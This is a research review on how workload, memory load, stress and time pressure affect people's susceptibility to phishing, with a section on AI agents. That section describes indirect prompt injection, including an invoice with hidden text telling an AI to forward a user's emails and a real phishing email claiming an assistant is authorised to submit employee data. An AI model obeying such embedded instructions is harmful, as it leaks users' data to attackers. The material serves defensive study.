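# Cognitive load and time pressure in human phishing susceptibility, and what they imply for AI agents

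## Phishing, people and AI agents: what is measured and how

Phishing is an attack in which a message impersonates a trusted party to get the recipient to reveal information, open something harmful or take an unauthorised action. Typically, an email that appears to come from a bank or an employer asks for a password or a payment, but attackers also use text messages and phone calls. Most phishing messages go out to very many people at once. In targeted or "spear" phishing, the attacker first collects details about one company or employee, such as the names of colleagues and suppliers, and builds the message around them. Both are forms of social engineering, the older and broader practice of getting past security by deceiving people instead of breaking into machines. *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks*, advice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA),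 gives the example of a stranger who claims to be a new employee or repair person and pieces together the information he needs by asking questions.

Many researchers believe that busy people are easier to phish. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (Montañez, Golob and Xu, 2020) reviews the psychology of such attacks and lists high workload and stress among the conditions that raise susceptibility. Susceptibility here means how likely a recipient is to do what a phishing message asks or to judge it genuine. The same concern now applies to language models that read email and act on it for their users. A model may have a lot of text to process, little room to reason, or a message marked "urgent", though that label doesn't necessarily mean the reader is short of time. Whether these conditions make models susceptible in the way people are depends on what researchers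 measure, and the usual measures of phishing differ more than their headline percentages suggest.

### What a recipient can check

A phishing email usually contains some sign that it is fraudulent. The sender's address may be wrong. *Phishing*, a guide for small businesses from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a bank writing from a Gmail account. Subtler forgeries change or drop a character or two of the real address. A link may display one destination and lead to another. Hovering the cursor over the link shows the real destination, unless the attacker has used a link-shortening service.

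Both of these checks examine material that the attacker prepared. A stronger check is to go outside the message, by phoning the supposed sender on a number from an old statement or the staff directory, or by logging in to the account without following the link. *Phishing attacks*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends using a second channel like this for all important requests that arrive by email. A verification step is an action that establishes who is asking, or whether the request is permitted, before anyone complies. It takes minutes, while looking at the address takes a second, and the NCSC accepts that employees who examined every email in depth would not have enough time left for their work.

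### Counting clicks and grading judgements

According to *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* (Althobaiti and Alsufyani, 2024), the most common way to test an organisation's staff is the simulated campaign. The organisation sends employees harmless imitations of phishing emails and logs who clicks, who types in a password and who reports the message. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 such campaigns at a large American university between 2016 and 2020, which delivered 192,840 emails to 19,341 faculty and staff. Recipients clicked in 12.5% of cases and reported the email in 5.6%. They opened 35% of the emails where the platform tracked opening, and 3.0% submitted login details when the scenario asked for them.

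A simulated phishing campaign catches people unprepared, in their own inboxes and under their usual workload, but its log is incomplete. An employee too busy to open the email is counted as a non-clicker, so a heavy workload could lower the click rate even if it made everyone who read the message more gullible. The large company described in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) did not record whether employees opened the emails. For data protection reasons, it also did not record whether the passwords they typed were real, so some apparent victims may have deliberately entered fake ones.

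Click rates also depend heavily on the email used. ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests* quotes a researcher at the NCSC as saying that an organisation can get "any result you want by adjusting the emails you send out". Staff at NIST built a rating method, the Phish Scale, to put click rates in context. It is based on the visible cues in the message, of which they list 23, and how well the message fits the recipient's job. For example, a request to pay an invoice fits an accounts clerk's job better than a laboratory scientist's.

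Results are also harder to interpret when the same people go through several campaigns, because a click usually brings up a training page and is therefore both a failure and the start of treatment. In the university data, employees who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20% of the time, against 9% for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues estimated that the click and its lesson together raised the later click rate by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Much of the raw difference reflected stable differences between employees, and they name a high-pressure role as one possibility. A click log can therefore include the effect of a demanding job, but an analyst cannot isolate that effect from the log alone.

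In a classification task, by contrast, participants know that they are judging emails, and the set includes genuine ones. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, gave 150 psychology undergraduates 20 phishing and 20 genuine emails. The students rated how malicious each email looked from 0 to 100 and chose to keep it, trash it or seek more information. On average they kept 26% of the phishing emails and trashed 22% of the genuine ones. A campaign cannot measure the second figure, which matters because a person who trashed everything would never fall for phishing but would also lose every email they needed for work. Students who did better on phishing emails tended to do somewhat worse on genuine ones (a correlation of −0.29), as one would expect if some were simply more suspicious than others.

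However, the setup was artificial. The students had just read a definition of phishing. They saw static pictures of emails, so they could not hover over links, and they were sorting a fictional doctoral student's mail, with nothing of their own at risk. Judging the emails was also their only task, whereas in an office it interrupts other work.

*Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016) reports two online experiments in which performance differed between people deciding whether an email was phishing and people deciding what to do with it. Performance did not differ with the order of the two tasks or with whether participants were told how common phishing was in the set. *Replication* (Canfield, Davis and colleagues, 2017) compared scores on a classification task with security records from the participants' own computers. The scores were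 unrelated to the presence of malicious software, files or web addresses. This is only limited evidence against using laboratory scores to predict real-world outcomes, because malicious software reaches computers by many routes, most of them unrelated to email.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is a set of methods for studying judgements made on uncertain evidence, and Canfield's group used it to separate two things that a click rate runs together. Call it a hit when a judge correctly flags a phishing email, and a false alarm when the judge flags a genuine one. Then

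d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. The formulas assume that every email arouses some suspicion and that phishing emails arouse more on average, though the distributions for phishing and genuine emails overlap. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages and measures how well the judge tells phishing from genuine emails. The criterion, c, is the amount of suspicion the judge requires before flagging an email, counted from the midpoint between the averages. A c of zero means the judge leans neither way, and a higher c means a more trusting judge.

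Take a judge who flags 80% of phishing emails and 20% of genuine ones. Sensitivity is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68, and the criterion is 0. Now let the judge get worse at catching phishing, in two different ways:

| Judge | Phishing flagged | Genuine flagged | d′ (approx.) | c (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Less sensitive | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| More trusting | 63% | 9% | 1.68 | 0.50 |

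Out of 100 phishing emails, the original judge lets 20 through, the less sensitive judge 30 and the more trusting judge 37. The trusting judge would do worst in a campaign, yet tells phishing from genuine email as well as the original judge and wrongly flags far fewer genuine messages. Lower sensitivity and greater trust could have quite different causes. A hurried reader who stops looking at sender addresses has less evidence and loses sensitivity, while one who sees the same evidence as before but approves doubtful requests because each query delays work has moved the criterion. Telling this second reader about the possible consequences of a mistake might help, since Canfield et al. found that people who expected worse consequences from their actions were less willing to treat emails as legitimate. It would do little for a reader who no longer looks at the address.

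Measured bias depends on how a researcher scores caution. The students in Kleitman and colleagues' study chose to seek more information for 8% of phishing emails and 7% of genuine ones. If one treats the group's averages as a single judge and counts only trashing an email as flagging it, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.18 and bias (c) is 0.18. If requests for information also count as flags, d′ is 1.20 and c is −0.05. Sensitivity hardly changes, but the group goes from slightly trusting to slightly suspicious. Kleitman and colleagues counted seeking information as correct for both kinds of email. That is sensible as a description of good practice, but it does not fit the formulas for d′ and c, because the same act then counts as a flag on a phishing email and as no flag on a genuine one.

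Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, a perfect score on a short test has no finite d′ without a correction. A single sensitivity value can also mix the effects of several persuasion techniques, as *Many phish in the 𝒞*, a paper on modelling security behaviour, points out. A fall in d′ therefore shows that discrimination got worse, but not which feature of the message caused it.

### How an AI agent handles an email

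An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as email, a browser or files to take actions over several steps. Suppose a user asks one to deal with their unread emails. Ordinary software fetches an email and adds its text to the model's context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. The window already holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the model has produced so far. The model then generates intermediate text to work out what the sender wants and what to do about it. The reasoning budget is the amount of this text the model may generate before it answers or acts.

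Next the model writes a tool call, a structured line that names a tool and supplies the details, for example "send email" with an address and a body. The surrounding software carries out the call and puts the result back into the context window, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. OpenAI says in *Understanding prompt injections* that it often designs its agents to ask the user for confirmation before important actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. Browser agents follow the same cycle on web pages. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes them as reading a page's underlying structure and appearance, planning a click or form entry, carrying it out and adjusting to the result.

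AI agents can do some of the checks that people use against phishing more easily than others. An agent can easily compare a link's text with its destination if the software passes on the destination. It can't phone anyone or consult a directory unless a developer has given it a tool for that.

### Agent phishing and indirect prompt injection

Agent phishing means deceiving an AI agent with a plausible request sent through a normal channel. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) includes an example email from its benchmark, a standard set of test cases. In it, a "senior integration architect" thanks a colleague, Chris, for an update, mentions their Thursday meeting, and asks Chris to reply with the current value of an API token, a string that works as a password between programs. Nothing in the email is addressed to a machine. A human assistant could fall for it in the same way, by believing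 that the architect is who he says he is and is entitled to the token.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions inside material that an AI system reads, so that the system treats data as commands. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a supplier's invoice in which an attacker has hidden an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant processing the file to forward the user's last ten emails to a certain address. A human bookkeeper would not see the instruction and would have no reason to obey it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes early attacks that were similarly crude, such as editing a Wikipedia article to include direct orders to visiting agents.

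Real attacks have since combined phishing with prompt injection. The same OpenAI article reproduces a 2025 email that opens with phishing, posing as a colleague's follow-up on "restructuring materials" with a believable list of tasks. The injection comes further down, where the email states that the reader's "assistant tool" has full authorisation to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system, which actually belongs to the attacker. In testing, the email worked half the time when the user had asked for in-depth research on the day's emails about a new-employee process.

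OpenAI classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering, while Wu and colleagues reserve "social engineering" for attacks that persuade an agent without any injection, such as a fake identity check that pops up during an online survey. The narrower usage is better for comparing agents with people, because a busy employee and an agent can receive the same deceptive request, whereas a line hidden in an invoice tests for a confusion that the employee is not prone to.

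Tan and colleagues draw this narrower boundary, excluding explicit instruction overrides and fake system messages from their attacks. Their agent receives an email's sender, subject, body and links, and returns an action, a draft reply if needed, and its reasoning. Like Canfield's group, they measure detection and behaviour separately, but they score both from what the agent does with the email. An email counts as detected if the agent reports, archives or ignores it or unsubscribes, and as complied with if the agent clicks, provides information or drafts an unsafe reply. The separation is necessary because models that almost always recognise a dangerous email when asked may still act on it as agents, according to 1Password, which makes password managers.

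Under these definitions, an agent can get credit for detecting a phishing email that it archived because the email looked dull. Unsubscribing counts as safe, although NIST tells people not to click the unsubscribe link in a suspected phishing email. The list of actions has no dedicated option for confirming a request through a separate channel. The scoring covers what the agent chooses and drafts, since nothing is sent.

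The benchmark includes genuine emails, but it combines the results for phishing and genuine emails into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of phishing caught and the share of flagged emails that were phishing. With equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails, the less sensitive judge in the table above would get an F1 of 0.70 and the more trusting judge 0.73. Scores that close would not show whether an agent had become worse at recognising fraud or more willing to go along with it. Reporting the false-alarm rate on genuine emails alongside the detection rate would be enough to distinguish the two.

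## Cognitive load, workload and stress in people reading email

People who say they were too busy to notice a phishing email may mean several things, and researchers measure each differently. Cognitive load is the demand that current tasks place on a person's limited working memory and attention. Working memory holds what someone is thinking about right now, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. Workload is the amount of work a person has to finish, usually within a set period. Stress here means arousal, a state of bodily alertness that raises heart rate and sweating. Fatigue is the loss of capacity that follows long effort or too little sleep.

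An accounts clerk with eighty invoices to approve at the end of the month has a high workload all day, but the invoices are routine and most take little thought. When a colleague reads out a bank account number and she has to remember it while she looks for a pen, her cognitive load jumps for a few seconds, though her workload barely changes. Later, her manager calls her in about a missing payment. While she waits outside his office, she is stressed but has nothing to do. By seven in the evening, the invoices are finished and the payment has turned up, but she is tired. A phishing email could arrive at any of these moments, and it may be more dangerous at some than at others.

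### A second task in the laboratory

Researchers can raise cognitive load without adding emails or setting a deadline by giving people something to remember while they judge each message. *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments that used this method, with 977 participants in total according to Binghamton University's *Phishing emails and multitasking don’t mix, new study shows*. Y94's *Multitasking Makes Workers More Vulnerable To Phishing Scams* (2025) reported that some participants had to remember eight digits and others two. The people with more to remember judged the emails less accurately.

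The effect seems to have been small. *Under Pressure, Even Trained Users Miss the Signs of Phishing* (Ahmad, 2025), a news summary produced with the help of generative AI, gives a regression coefficient of −0.124 for accuracy in the first experiment (p = .049). The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if load had no effect, is only just below the usual threshold of .05. If the coefficient is standardised, as its symbol usually indicates, the two groups differed by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Two of the universities involved announced that accuracy had "plummeted", which is hard to reconcile with an effect of that size.

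In the second experiment, participants read a short memo, and half of them then saw a message reminding them to watch for phishing before they turned to the inbox. *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds* (Parker, 2025) gives "Be cautious, some messages may be phishing attempts" as an example of the wording. The reminded participants were more accurate (a coefficient of 0.230, p < .001, in Ahmad's summary), and memory load reduced their accuracy less. The reminder gave them little new information, since their instructions already included spotting phishing. Lu and colleagues think it reactivated a goal that the memory task had pushed out of mind.

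However, higher accuracy on a mixed set of emails doesn't show whether the reminder helped people tell phishing from legitimate emails (a higher d′) or made people who were too trusting more suspicious of every email (a lower c).

Press accounts of the experiments contradict one another on which phishing messages people found hardest to detect. Some of the emails were gain-framed, promising a reward such as a gift card, and others were loss-framed, threatening a penalty such as a locked account. Co-author Milena Head told Lawson (2025, *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing*) that gain-framed messages are harder to detect, especially under high load. Parker reported much the same. But Binghamton University quotes another co-author, Jinglu Jiang, as saying that loss-based messages are "hardest to detect, no matter what you do", although the same article reports that such messages often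 put readers on their guard.

The paper's abstract claims only that the reminder mattered more for gain-framed phishing than for loss-framed phishing. This would happen if readers were already wary of threats and had little room to improve, or if threats fooled them so thoroughly that a reminder didn't help. Most of the accounts favour the first explanation, but the abstract doesn't say which kind of message was harder to spot.

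In *What makes people click*, a doctoral thesis on email fraud, Jones (2016) also found that a second task can impair judgement. In her Study 6, participants judged whether emails were legitimate less accurately when they did a verbal task at the same time. Reading an email is verbal, and so is repeating digits under one's breath, so the second tasks in both experiments may have interfered with reading in particular rather than with judgement in general.

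Steering model trains competes less directly with reading, and Nasser, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, found that making this task harder did not make people worse at judging emails. For 15 minutes, 50 undergraduates worked on two screens. On one, they sent odd-numbered trains to odd terminals and even-numbered trains to even ones, with seven seconds to decide about each. On the other, they sorted emails into trustworthy and suspicious at their own pace. As the railway grew from two lines to three and then four, performance on the emails if anything rose (p = .06).

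Nasser and colleagues suspect that practice explains the rise, because every student did the three levels in order from easiest to hardest. They also suggest that the trains may have been too easy, or just demanding enough to keep the students alert. No one sorted emails without also watching trains, so the experiment would have missed any harm to performance that watching two lines already caused. The students could also have kept their accuracy up by answering fewer emails as the trains demanded more attention.

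The scoring is also puzzling. The paper defines the score as the number of phishing emails correctly identified divided by the total number of emails answered. Half of the emails were phishing, so a perfect student should have scored about 0.5. Yet the students who did better on separate tests of recognising phishing cues averaged 0.54, and the others averaged 0.46. If the score actually counted correct answers on both kinds of email, the students performed close to chance, and there was little room for load to reduce their accuracy.

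*Forest or trees* (Conway, Yu and colleagues, 2025) scored phishing and genuine emails separately and found that cognitive load had opposite effects on how accurately people judged them. The researchers recruited 100 people online and analysed the answers of 87. Before each email, about half of the participants memorised a pattern of four blue cells in a grid of twelve, shown for two seconds, which they reproduced after judging the email. In the regression models, the memory task lowered the share of phishing emails judged correctly by about 7 percentage points (p = .044) and raised the share for genuine emails by about 9 points (p = .008).

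Conway and colleagues conclude that catching phishing takes effortful thought, which the grid disrupted. They found the better performance on genuine emails surprising, and suggest that a harder task may have made people concentrate more. There is a simpler explanation, which is that load made people more trusting. Across both groups, participants judged 81% of phishing emails and 80% of genuine ones correctly. Spreading the groups evenly around those averages gives the following rough picture:

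| | Phishing flagged | Genuine flagged | d′ (approx.) | c (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory task | 85% | 25% | 1.7 | −0.18 |
| Memory task | 77% | 15% | 1.8 | 0.15 |

Sensitivity hardly changes, while the criterion moves from slightly suspicious to slightly trusting. The figures are only illustrative, because the two regression models adjust for different things. The researchers also chose the variables in each model by how well they improved the fit, which tends to make p-values too small. But if load does mainly shift the criterion, that helps explain why a short warning helps.

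Conway and colleagues also recorded which parts of each email people inspected. The emails appeared blurred, with labels such as "logo" and "sender's address", and participants clicked on one part at a time to make it legible. They opened the sender's address in about three-quarters of the phishing emails. They judged these emails correctly 75% of the time when they opened the address, and 97% of the time when they did not.

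People had no need to check the address when something else had already revealed the fraud, so they probably checked it on the emails they found difficult. The findings therefore do not show that checking the address is harmful. None of the inspection measures predicted success on phishing emails. On genuine emails, people who spent longer on the sign-off did better, while those who spent longer on the logo or the greeting did worse. The researchers did not test whether the memory task changed these habits, so it is unclear whether people under load look in different places.

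### Fuller inboxes

Office workers are more often busy with a lot of email than with anything like remembering a grid. In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) varied the number of emails that participants had to classify as legitimate or not. In the first of three experiments, a large number of emails made the task seem harder. The second varied how common phishing was, and participants were less sensitive to phishing when it was rare. In the third, a large number of emails lowered accuracy when half of them were phishing.

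That last result matters for the others because phishing is rare in a real inbox. Email volume reduced accuracy in a set where half the messages were fraudulent, a proportion no office worker faces. In Canfield's experiments, described earlier, telling participants how common phishing was did not change their performance, but Sarno and Neider changed how often people actually encountered it. Their participants also detected phishing at close to chance level throughout, yet were overconfident and rated the task as easy. Extra load can't make people much worse when they are already near guessing, so these experiments may understate the effect of load on more capable readers.

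In all of these experiments, participants knew they were judging whether emails were genuine. By contrast, in *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues hid the purpose of the study from their 26 participants. Each participant played a temporary office worker organising an event in place of a sick colleague. They had to fill in a planning spreadsheet using emails in the inbox and report anything suspicious. Everyone completed two 15-minute sessions, one with 15 emails and one with 30, and two of the emails in each session were phishing.

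Participants rated the session with the fuller inbox as more demanding. Only three finished it early, while 14 finished the lighter session at least a minute early. Wrist sensors recorded more peaks in skin conductance, a sign of arousal (5.3 per minute, against 3.6 in the lighter session), though only 14 people gave usable data. Participants spent an average of 11 seconds reading each email, compared with 21 in the lighter session. Yet only 8 of the 26 clicked on at least one phishing email in the fuller session, compared with 12 in the lighter one.

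This difference was not statistically significant (p = .39), and the study is too small to rule out much. Four people clicked in both sessions and ten in neither, so the comparison depends on the other twelve. Eight of them clicked only under low workload and four only under high workload. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from 41 percentage points fewer clickers under high workload to 10 points more. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a 10-point rise, which would matter to most employers.

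The unexpected direction of the result led Zhuo and colleagues to look for an explanation in the data they already had. In each session, one phishing email used general terms such as "report" or "document" that could plausibly relate to the event, while the other had less to do with it. The numbers of participants who clicked were:

| | Low workload | High workload |
|---|---|---|
| Task-relevant phishing email | 11 | 8 |
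| Less relevant phishing email | 5 | 0 |
| At least one of the two | 12 | 8 |

Under high workload, participants were significantly more likely to click on the relevant email than on the other (p = .013). Under low workload, the difference was not significant (p = .077). Zhuo and colleagues concluded that relevance matters when workload is high. In a later paper, they described the finding as greater susceptibility to relevant phishing under high workload than under low.

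The counts do not support that description, since clicks on relevant emails fell from 11 to 8. The gap between relevant and less relevant emails grew only from six clicks to eight. One comparison passing the significance threshold while another just misses it is not evidence that the two differ. The largest change was that busy people clicked on none of the less relevant phishing emails. Zhuo and colleagues warn that this analysis was exploratory and that they did not correct for multiple tests.

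Busy participants also left a larger share of their emails unread, and the researchers counted people who never opened a phishing email as not having clicked. The logs of workplace campaigns have the same problem. Two participants said they would have gone back to some of the emails if they'd had time. Another finished the lighter session a few minutes early, went back to the less relevant messages and clicked on phishing links. Heavy workload may postpone some clicks instead of preventing them, and a 15-minute session would not record the later ones.

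In a larger experiment, reported in *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024) gave 115 students and staff 20 or 30 emails to process in 15 minutes. Both sets included the same four phishing emails, which the researchers had drafted with a language model from public information about a university club, as an attacker might. Participants counted as falling for an email if they submitted login or card details or opened the malicious attachment. On average, they fell for 2.79 of the four under low workload (20 emails) and 2.60 under high workload (30 emails).

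The larger sample gives a much narrower range of plausible effects. The reported averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.54 fewer successful phishing emails per person to 0.16 more, so ten extra emails are unlikely to raise the success rate by more than about four percentage points. The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of high cognitive load, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the session or in their physiological signs of load, although those with the fuller inbox read each email faster. Three of the four phishing emails also fooled at least 70% of participants, which left less room for workload to raise the success rate.

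When Zhuo and colleagues asked people why they had fallen for phishing emails, time pressure was the second most common reason (69 mentions), after trust in the sender (94). But people with fewer emails to process had fallen for at least as many phishing emails as those with more. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask victims whether haste was to blame.

### Workload and clicks in hospitals

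Simulated phishing campaigns test people in their real inboxes, but researchers can't control their workload. Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues (2020), in *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links*, surveyed staff at two American hospital networks and matched 397 people's answers to whether they had clicked on a simulated phishing email. To measure workload, the researchers asked employees how often they felt busy or rushed, how often they felt under pressure, and whether the amount of work they did interfered with how well they did it.

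Employees who reported a heavier workload were more likely to have clicked (standardised coefficient 0.16, p = .001), and the association held in each network separately. Their stated intention to follow security policy did not predict clicking, and workload was the only main factor that did. Even so, workload predicted little, since the full model explained only 4.4% of the variation in clicking. The analysis covers only 12.8% of the employees who received the survey, and the most overworked may have been the least likely to answer.

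The survey also went out about six weeks after the phishing email, a delay Jalali and colleagues chose so that the experience of clicking would not affect people's answers. It therefore measured how overloaded employees generally felt rather than how much they had on their minds when the email arrived. A ward nurse who describes her job as relentless may still have read the email during a quiet half-hour.

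Perceived overload may also be confounded with how much of their email people open. Suppose two employees would each click on one in five of the phishing emails they open, but one opens 90% of her email and the other opens half. They will click on 18% and 10% of the phishing emails they receive, although they are equally easy to fool once they open one. If opening more email also makes the first employee feel overloaded, survey data will show that overloaded people click more.

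Jalali and colleagues asked employees how many emails they received each day and found no significant relationship between that number and clicking. This counts against exposure as the whole explanation, but the answers fell into only four bands, and the top band combined everyone who received more than about 30 emails a day. The number of emails received is also a poor measure of the number opened. A stronger analysis would compare busy and less busy employees among those known to have read the phishing email.

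A 2011 study by Vishwanath and colleagues, described by Montañez and colleagues, raises the same difficulty. It surveyed undergraduates after two phishing attacks on their university. Students with a higher email load, meaning that they dealt with more email, tended to respond automatically and so to be more vulnerable. Someone who handles a lot of email may have learned to answer quickly and would do so even on a quiet day. The association could therefore reflect habit more than a shortage of attention at the time.

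### Stress and fatigue

The evidence on stress is thinner than the evidence on load, and much of it comes from experiments designed to vary something else. In the 26-person experiment by Zhuo and colleagues, arousal rose with workload and fewer people clicked, although the drop in clicks was not significant. In their experiment with 115 people, they found no significant correlation between physiological stress and the number of phishing emails a participant fell for. Processing a pretend inbox is only mildly stressful, so we can learn little from either result about an employee who has just had bad news.

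Hörnemann, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effects of Cybersecurity Awareness and Decision-Making Under Risk*, set out to study how stress affects the detection of malicious emails. They gave 31 people five seconds to classify each of 40 emails, divided into four sets of ten. The sets differed in whether coloured markings labelled the emails as malicious or legitimate, and whether those labels were right. The design can show whether markings help hurried people, but not how stress affects them, because there were no unstressed readers for comparison and a five-second limit creates time pressure without necessarily making anyone anxious.

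Experiments outside phishing have induced stress more directly. *Stress and risk* (Parslow and Rose, 2022), a preregistered laboratory study of acute stress in 194 people making risky choices, found no significant overall difference in attitudes to risk. Other laboratory studies have found that stress leads people to take more risks in some tasks. Neither result transfers easily to email, because participants choosing between gambles know there is a risk, while the victim of a good phishing email usually doesn't.

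Discussions of hospital security often mention fatigue, but direct measurements of it are hard to find. In *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital*, Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues (2022) list fatigue among the factors that make phishing difficult to detect, but they did not measure it in their own campaigns at an Italian hospital. They also credit Jalali and colleagues with finding that staff with more work and more fatigue were less likely to detect phishing. The survey in that study asked about workload and pressure, not fatigue.

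The Italian campaigns did measure the effect of the message. In the first one, 7% of the staff who received a generic email clicked on its link, compared with 55% of those who received an email about mandatory training that many of them still had to complete. That difference of 48 percentage points could easily hide the effect of a long shift, so a study comparing rested and tired staff would have to send both groups equally convincing messages.

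### Effort spent on judging legitimacy

A demanding task can also protect people, if the demand comes from examining the email. In their review, Zhuo and colleagues cite a simulated phishing study in which people with high cognitive load were less susceptible when the load came from working out whether the message was legitimate. They also cite a campaign at a financial institution, where employees who evaluated emails more carefully were less likely to click. An accounts clerk trying to remember a bank account number and one puzzling over a strange sender address would both score high on a questionnaire about mental effort, but only the second is checking for fraud.

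Reading time is no better a measure of this effort. Participants in the experiment by Conway and colleagues spent an average of 18 seconds on correct judgements and 22 seconds on wrong ones, probably because they lingered over emails they found difficult. In the 115-person experiment by Zhuo and colleagues, longer reading was associated with safer behaviour for two of the phishing emails. People who clicked on a fake Google document link and then gave away their password had read the email for an average of 2.5 seconds, compared with 6.6 seconds for those who clicked but went no further, though the second group had only six people.

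The two experiments also had different results for checking the sender's address. Zhuo and colleagues tracked eye movements and found that people who looked at the sender of more phishing emails fell for fewer of them (a correlation of −0.36), whereas Conway and colleagues found no benefit. The difference in instructions may explain this. Conway's participants knew they had to judge every email, so checking the address mainly showed that they were unsure. Zhuo's participants were trying to organise a club event and no one had told them to expect phishing, so looking at the sender may have been a sign that they had begun to question the message.

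After the session, the researchers told participants which emails were phishing and asked 102 of them to circle anything suspicious on paper copies. The participants found at least one warning sign in 383 of 408 cases, most often the sender. People find such signs more easily after being told that they exist, but few of these participants lacked the knowledge to recognise one. Participants explained 94 mistakes by saying they had trusted the sender, but in only 10 of those cases had they looked at the sender's details for more than two seconds.

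## Time pressure and urgent wording in people

Glancing at the sender takes a second or two, so haste is an obvious possible explanation when people skip it. Haste can involve three different things. Time pressure is a real limit on the time available to judge a message, such as when a meeting starts in two minutes. An urgency cue is wording that calls for a quick response ("your account will close at midnight"), whether or not time is short. Felt hurry is the reader's own sense of being rushed.

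Urgency cues in an email and time pressure on its reader can occur separately. Suppose a retired teacher reads "act now to keep your pension account" on a free Sunday afternoon. Despite the wording, he has time to ring the pension provider on Monday or ask his daughter to have a look. A pharmacist with forty seconds before her next patient opens a calmly worded email about a new delivery form and has no time to check where the link leads. Advice to distrust urgent language might protect the teacher but would not help the pharmacist. A longer gap between patients would help her, but extra time would make no difference to the teacher because he already has enough.

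People can feel hurried even when they have plenty of time and the email they are reading has no urgent wording. For example, a man whose watch is an hour fast may rush through a calm email. People can also be short of time without feeling hurried, like a woman who has forgotten that her meeting starts in two minutes.

Many studies of security behaviour blur these differences. Raywood-Burke's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Load and Subjective Time Pressure* (2023), separates objective time pressure, a hard limit, from subjective time pressure, which includes both urgent wording and a person's stress about time. That is an improvement, but it assumes that urgent wording makes readers feel hurried. The thesis itself contains good evidence that some readers find such wording suspicious instead.

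### Deadlines on the reader

Several experiments have found that people judge messages less accurately under time pressure. Raywood-Burke cites *Why people keep falling for phishing scams* (Butavicius, Taib and Han, 2022) as showing that hard time limits can make people more susceptible to phishing emails. In Study 3 of the thesis on email fraud, Jones found that time pressure made people less accurate at classifying emails as legitimate or not. Accuracy could drop because people become worse at telling the two kinds of email apart, more inclined to judge any email legitimate, or both.

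Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, did calculate sensitivity. They recruited 170 people through the Chinese messaging service WeChat and showed them 16 scenarios in words and pictures, half of them fraudulent. Some scenarios offered a gain and others threatened a loss. Half of the participants had no time limit. The other half had a limit on each scenario, set at the first group's average answering time and rounded up, so an average of 36.4 seconds became a limit of 40. When the time ran out, the platform moved on, and the instructions warned that missing answers could affect payment.

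The time limit lowered sensitivity (p = .006). Lyu and colleagues give an average d′ of 2.49 without the limit and 1.70 with it, but these figures seem to be totals for the two types of fraud, because the averages for each type (1.22 for gains and 0.88 for losses) add up to the midpoint of those two figures. The typical d′ was therefore about 1.25 without a limit and 0.85 with one. The difference is about 0.43 standard deviations, larger than the effect of memory load in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

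Nearly all of the time limit's harm came in scenarios that threatened a loss. The limit made no significant difference in scenarios that offered a gain, and its effects in the two kinds of scenario differed significantly (p = .026). Lyu and colleagues suggest that an offer of easy money is such a strong sign of fraud that even hurried people notice it.

The measurements are rough, however. Each d′ is based on only four fraudulent and four legitimate scenarios, so many participants must have scored 0% or 100%, and the paper's formulas don't correct for such scores. The paper also describes the answer scale in opposite directions in two places, presumably by mistake, because scoring the answers as described would give people who spotted the frauds a negative d′. The results don't include the criterion, which measures response bias, so we can't tell whether the time limit also made people more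 trusting or more suspicious.

The limit also may not have reduced reading time much. Answering times usually have a long tail of slow responses that pulls up the average, so most of the unhurried group would probably have finished within the limit. Yet on a questionnaire after the task, people with the limit reported feeling much more time pressure, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations, so the countdown may have affected how rushed they felt more than how much time they had to read.

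Raywood-Burke's last experiment used tighter time limits and found that they had almost no effect. Participants imagined that they were Christie, an employee of a fictitious technology supplier. For each of 30 emails, they rated how likely it was to be genuine and then chose whether to respond. People in an earlier experiment had taken an average of 26 seconds per email without a limit, so Raywood-Burke randomly assigned 270 new participants to limits of 13, 19.5, 26, 32.5 or 39 seconds, with a timer on the screen.

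The time limits made a significant difference to the response rate for only two of the 30 emails. People with less time were more likely to respond to one and less likely to respond to the other. Ratings of genuineness differed for only one email. With 30 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one or two significant results would be normal even if the limits had no effect.

The emails explain much of the apparent inconsistency between these results and the others. Raywood-Burke showed participants only the text, without sender addresses or visible link destinations, so nothing in an email settled whether it was phishing. A deadline therefore couldn't do harm by stopping people from checking the address. The experiment found no sign of a general shift towards complying with requests, which it could have detected, but it could not have detected a reduced ability to tell phishing from legitimate emails.

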